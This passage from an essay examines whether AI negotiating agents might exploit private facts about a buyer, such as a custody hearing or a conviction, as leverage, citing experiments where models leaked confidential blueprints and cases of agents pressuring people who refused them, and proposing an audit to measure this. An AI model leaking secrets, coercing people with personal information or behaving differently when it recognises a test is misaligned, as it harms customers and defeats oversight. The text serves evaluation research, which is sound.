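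Anthropic's other experiments make that explanation doubtful. In one, emails assured the model that it would not be replaced, but the company was turning away from the goal the model had been given. The model received a request for confidential blueprints, supposedly from a rival firm. All 16 models sent them in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. A frustrated goal was therefore enough to produce a serious breach, though someone had requested the leak and the model didn't have to think of threatening anybody.

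Someone always stands in the way of a bargaining agent's goal, since every buyer would like to pay less. The two maintainers were in a similar position to Dana because each refused an agent something it needed, and neither had threatened the agent's existence. Their cases make it plausible that an agent would research a stubborn buyer and put pressure on her, but they don't show how often this would happen, because thousands of agents may have accepted a refusal without anyone writing about it.

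An agent in a negotiation also has an easier alternative to pressure than the agents in these cases had. It can lower its price by $10,000 and try again, while the agent in Shambaugh's case had nothing to concede. Cosentino and colleagues' car sellers conceded readily, even with a list of the buyer's priorities and instructions to use it as leverage. A model that a vendor has trained only to raise the closing price might concede less readily.

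The vendor's agent is perhaps more likely to use the custody hearing than the conviction. It could use the hearing just by offering $885,700 and waiting, whereas using the conviction would mean writing something that looks like a threat, which safety training now discourages. The blackmail test would not detect the use of the hearing, because it checks for a threatening message and there wouldn't be one.

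### A test that would tell

Researchers could test whether agents use private facts as leverage unprompted by adapting the audit that reruns a negotiation with and without the hearing in Dana's file. The agent would face no threat, and it could accept a lower price, walk away or consult its manager. The researchers would place the personal fact among several hundred routine emails so that it didn't stand out. The buyer could follow a fixed script, because the test measures the agent's behavior rather than a real person's reaction.

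They would vary one email at random:

| What the email mentions | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Dana or her deadlines | The agent's normal price and conduct |
| The hospital group's financial year ends on Friday | How the agent uses a business deadline |
| Dana has a custody hearing on Friday | Whether it treats a family deadline the same way |
| Dana has an old conviction | Whether it mentions or hints at a fact with no bearing on the deal |

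The important comparison is between the two deadlines. If the agent charges more for both, it does not distinguish a company's deadline from a parent's. If it charges more only for the year-end, it is not using the hearing as leverage, even though nobody told it not to. The researchers could then repeat the experiment under more pressure, first with a buyer who refuses several offers, then with a manager who says that the firm will close without this sale. The results would show how much pressure it takes before an agent uses the conviction as leverage.

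The experiment would have to be large, because a threat that is rare in each negotiation could still be common across all of them. If an agent makes no threats in n independent runs, its true rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

3 / n

A model that makes no threats in 100 runs, the number Anthropic used for each model, could still make them in 3% of negotiations. At that rate, an agent that held 100,000 negotiations a year could threaten 3,000 people. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a threat, and an agent with a rate of one in 10,000 would still make about ten threats a year. Simulated negotiations are cheap enough to make this practical, although the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

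An agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. Researchers with access to its internal workings could check for this by repeating the runs while suppressing the signs of recognition, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A vendor usually can't do that, but it has the messages its agent has sent to real customers. It could search them for mentions of illness, family or criminal records, and compare the prices paid by customers whose files contained such facts with those paid by similar customers whose files didn't.
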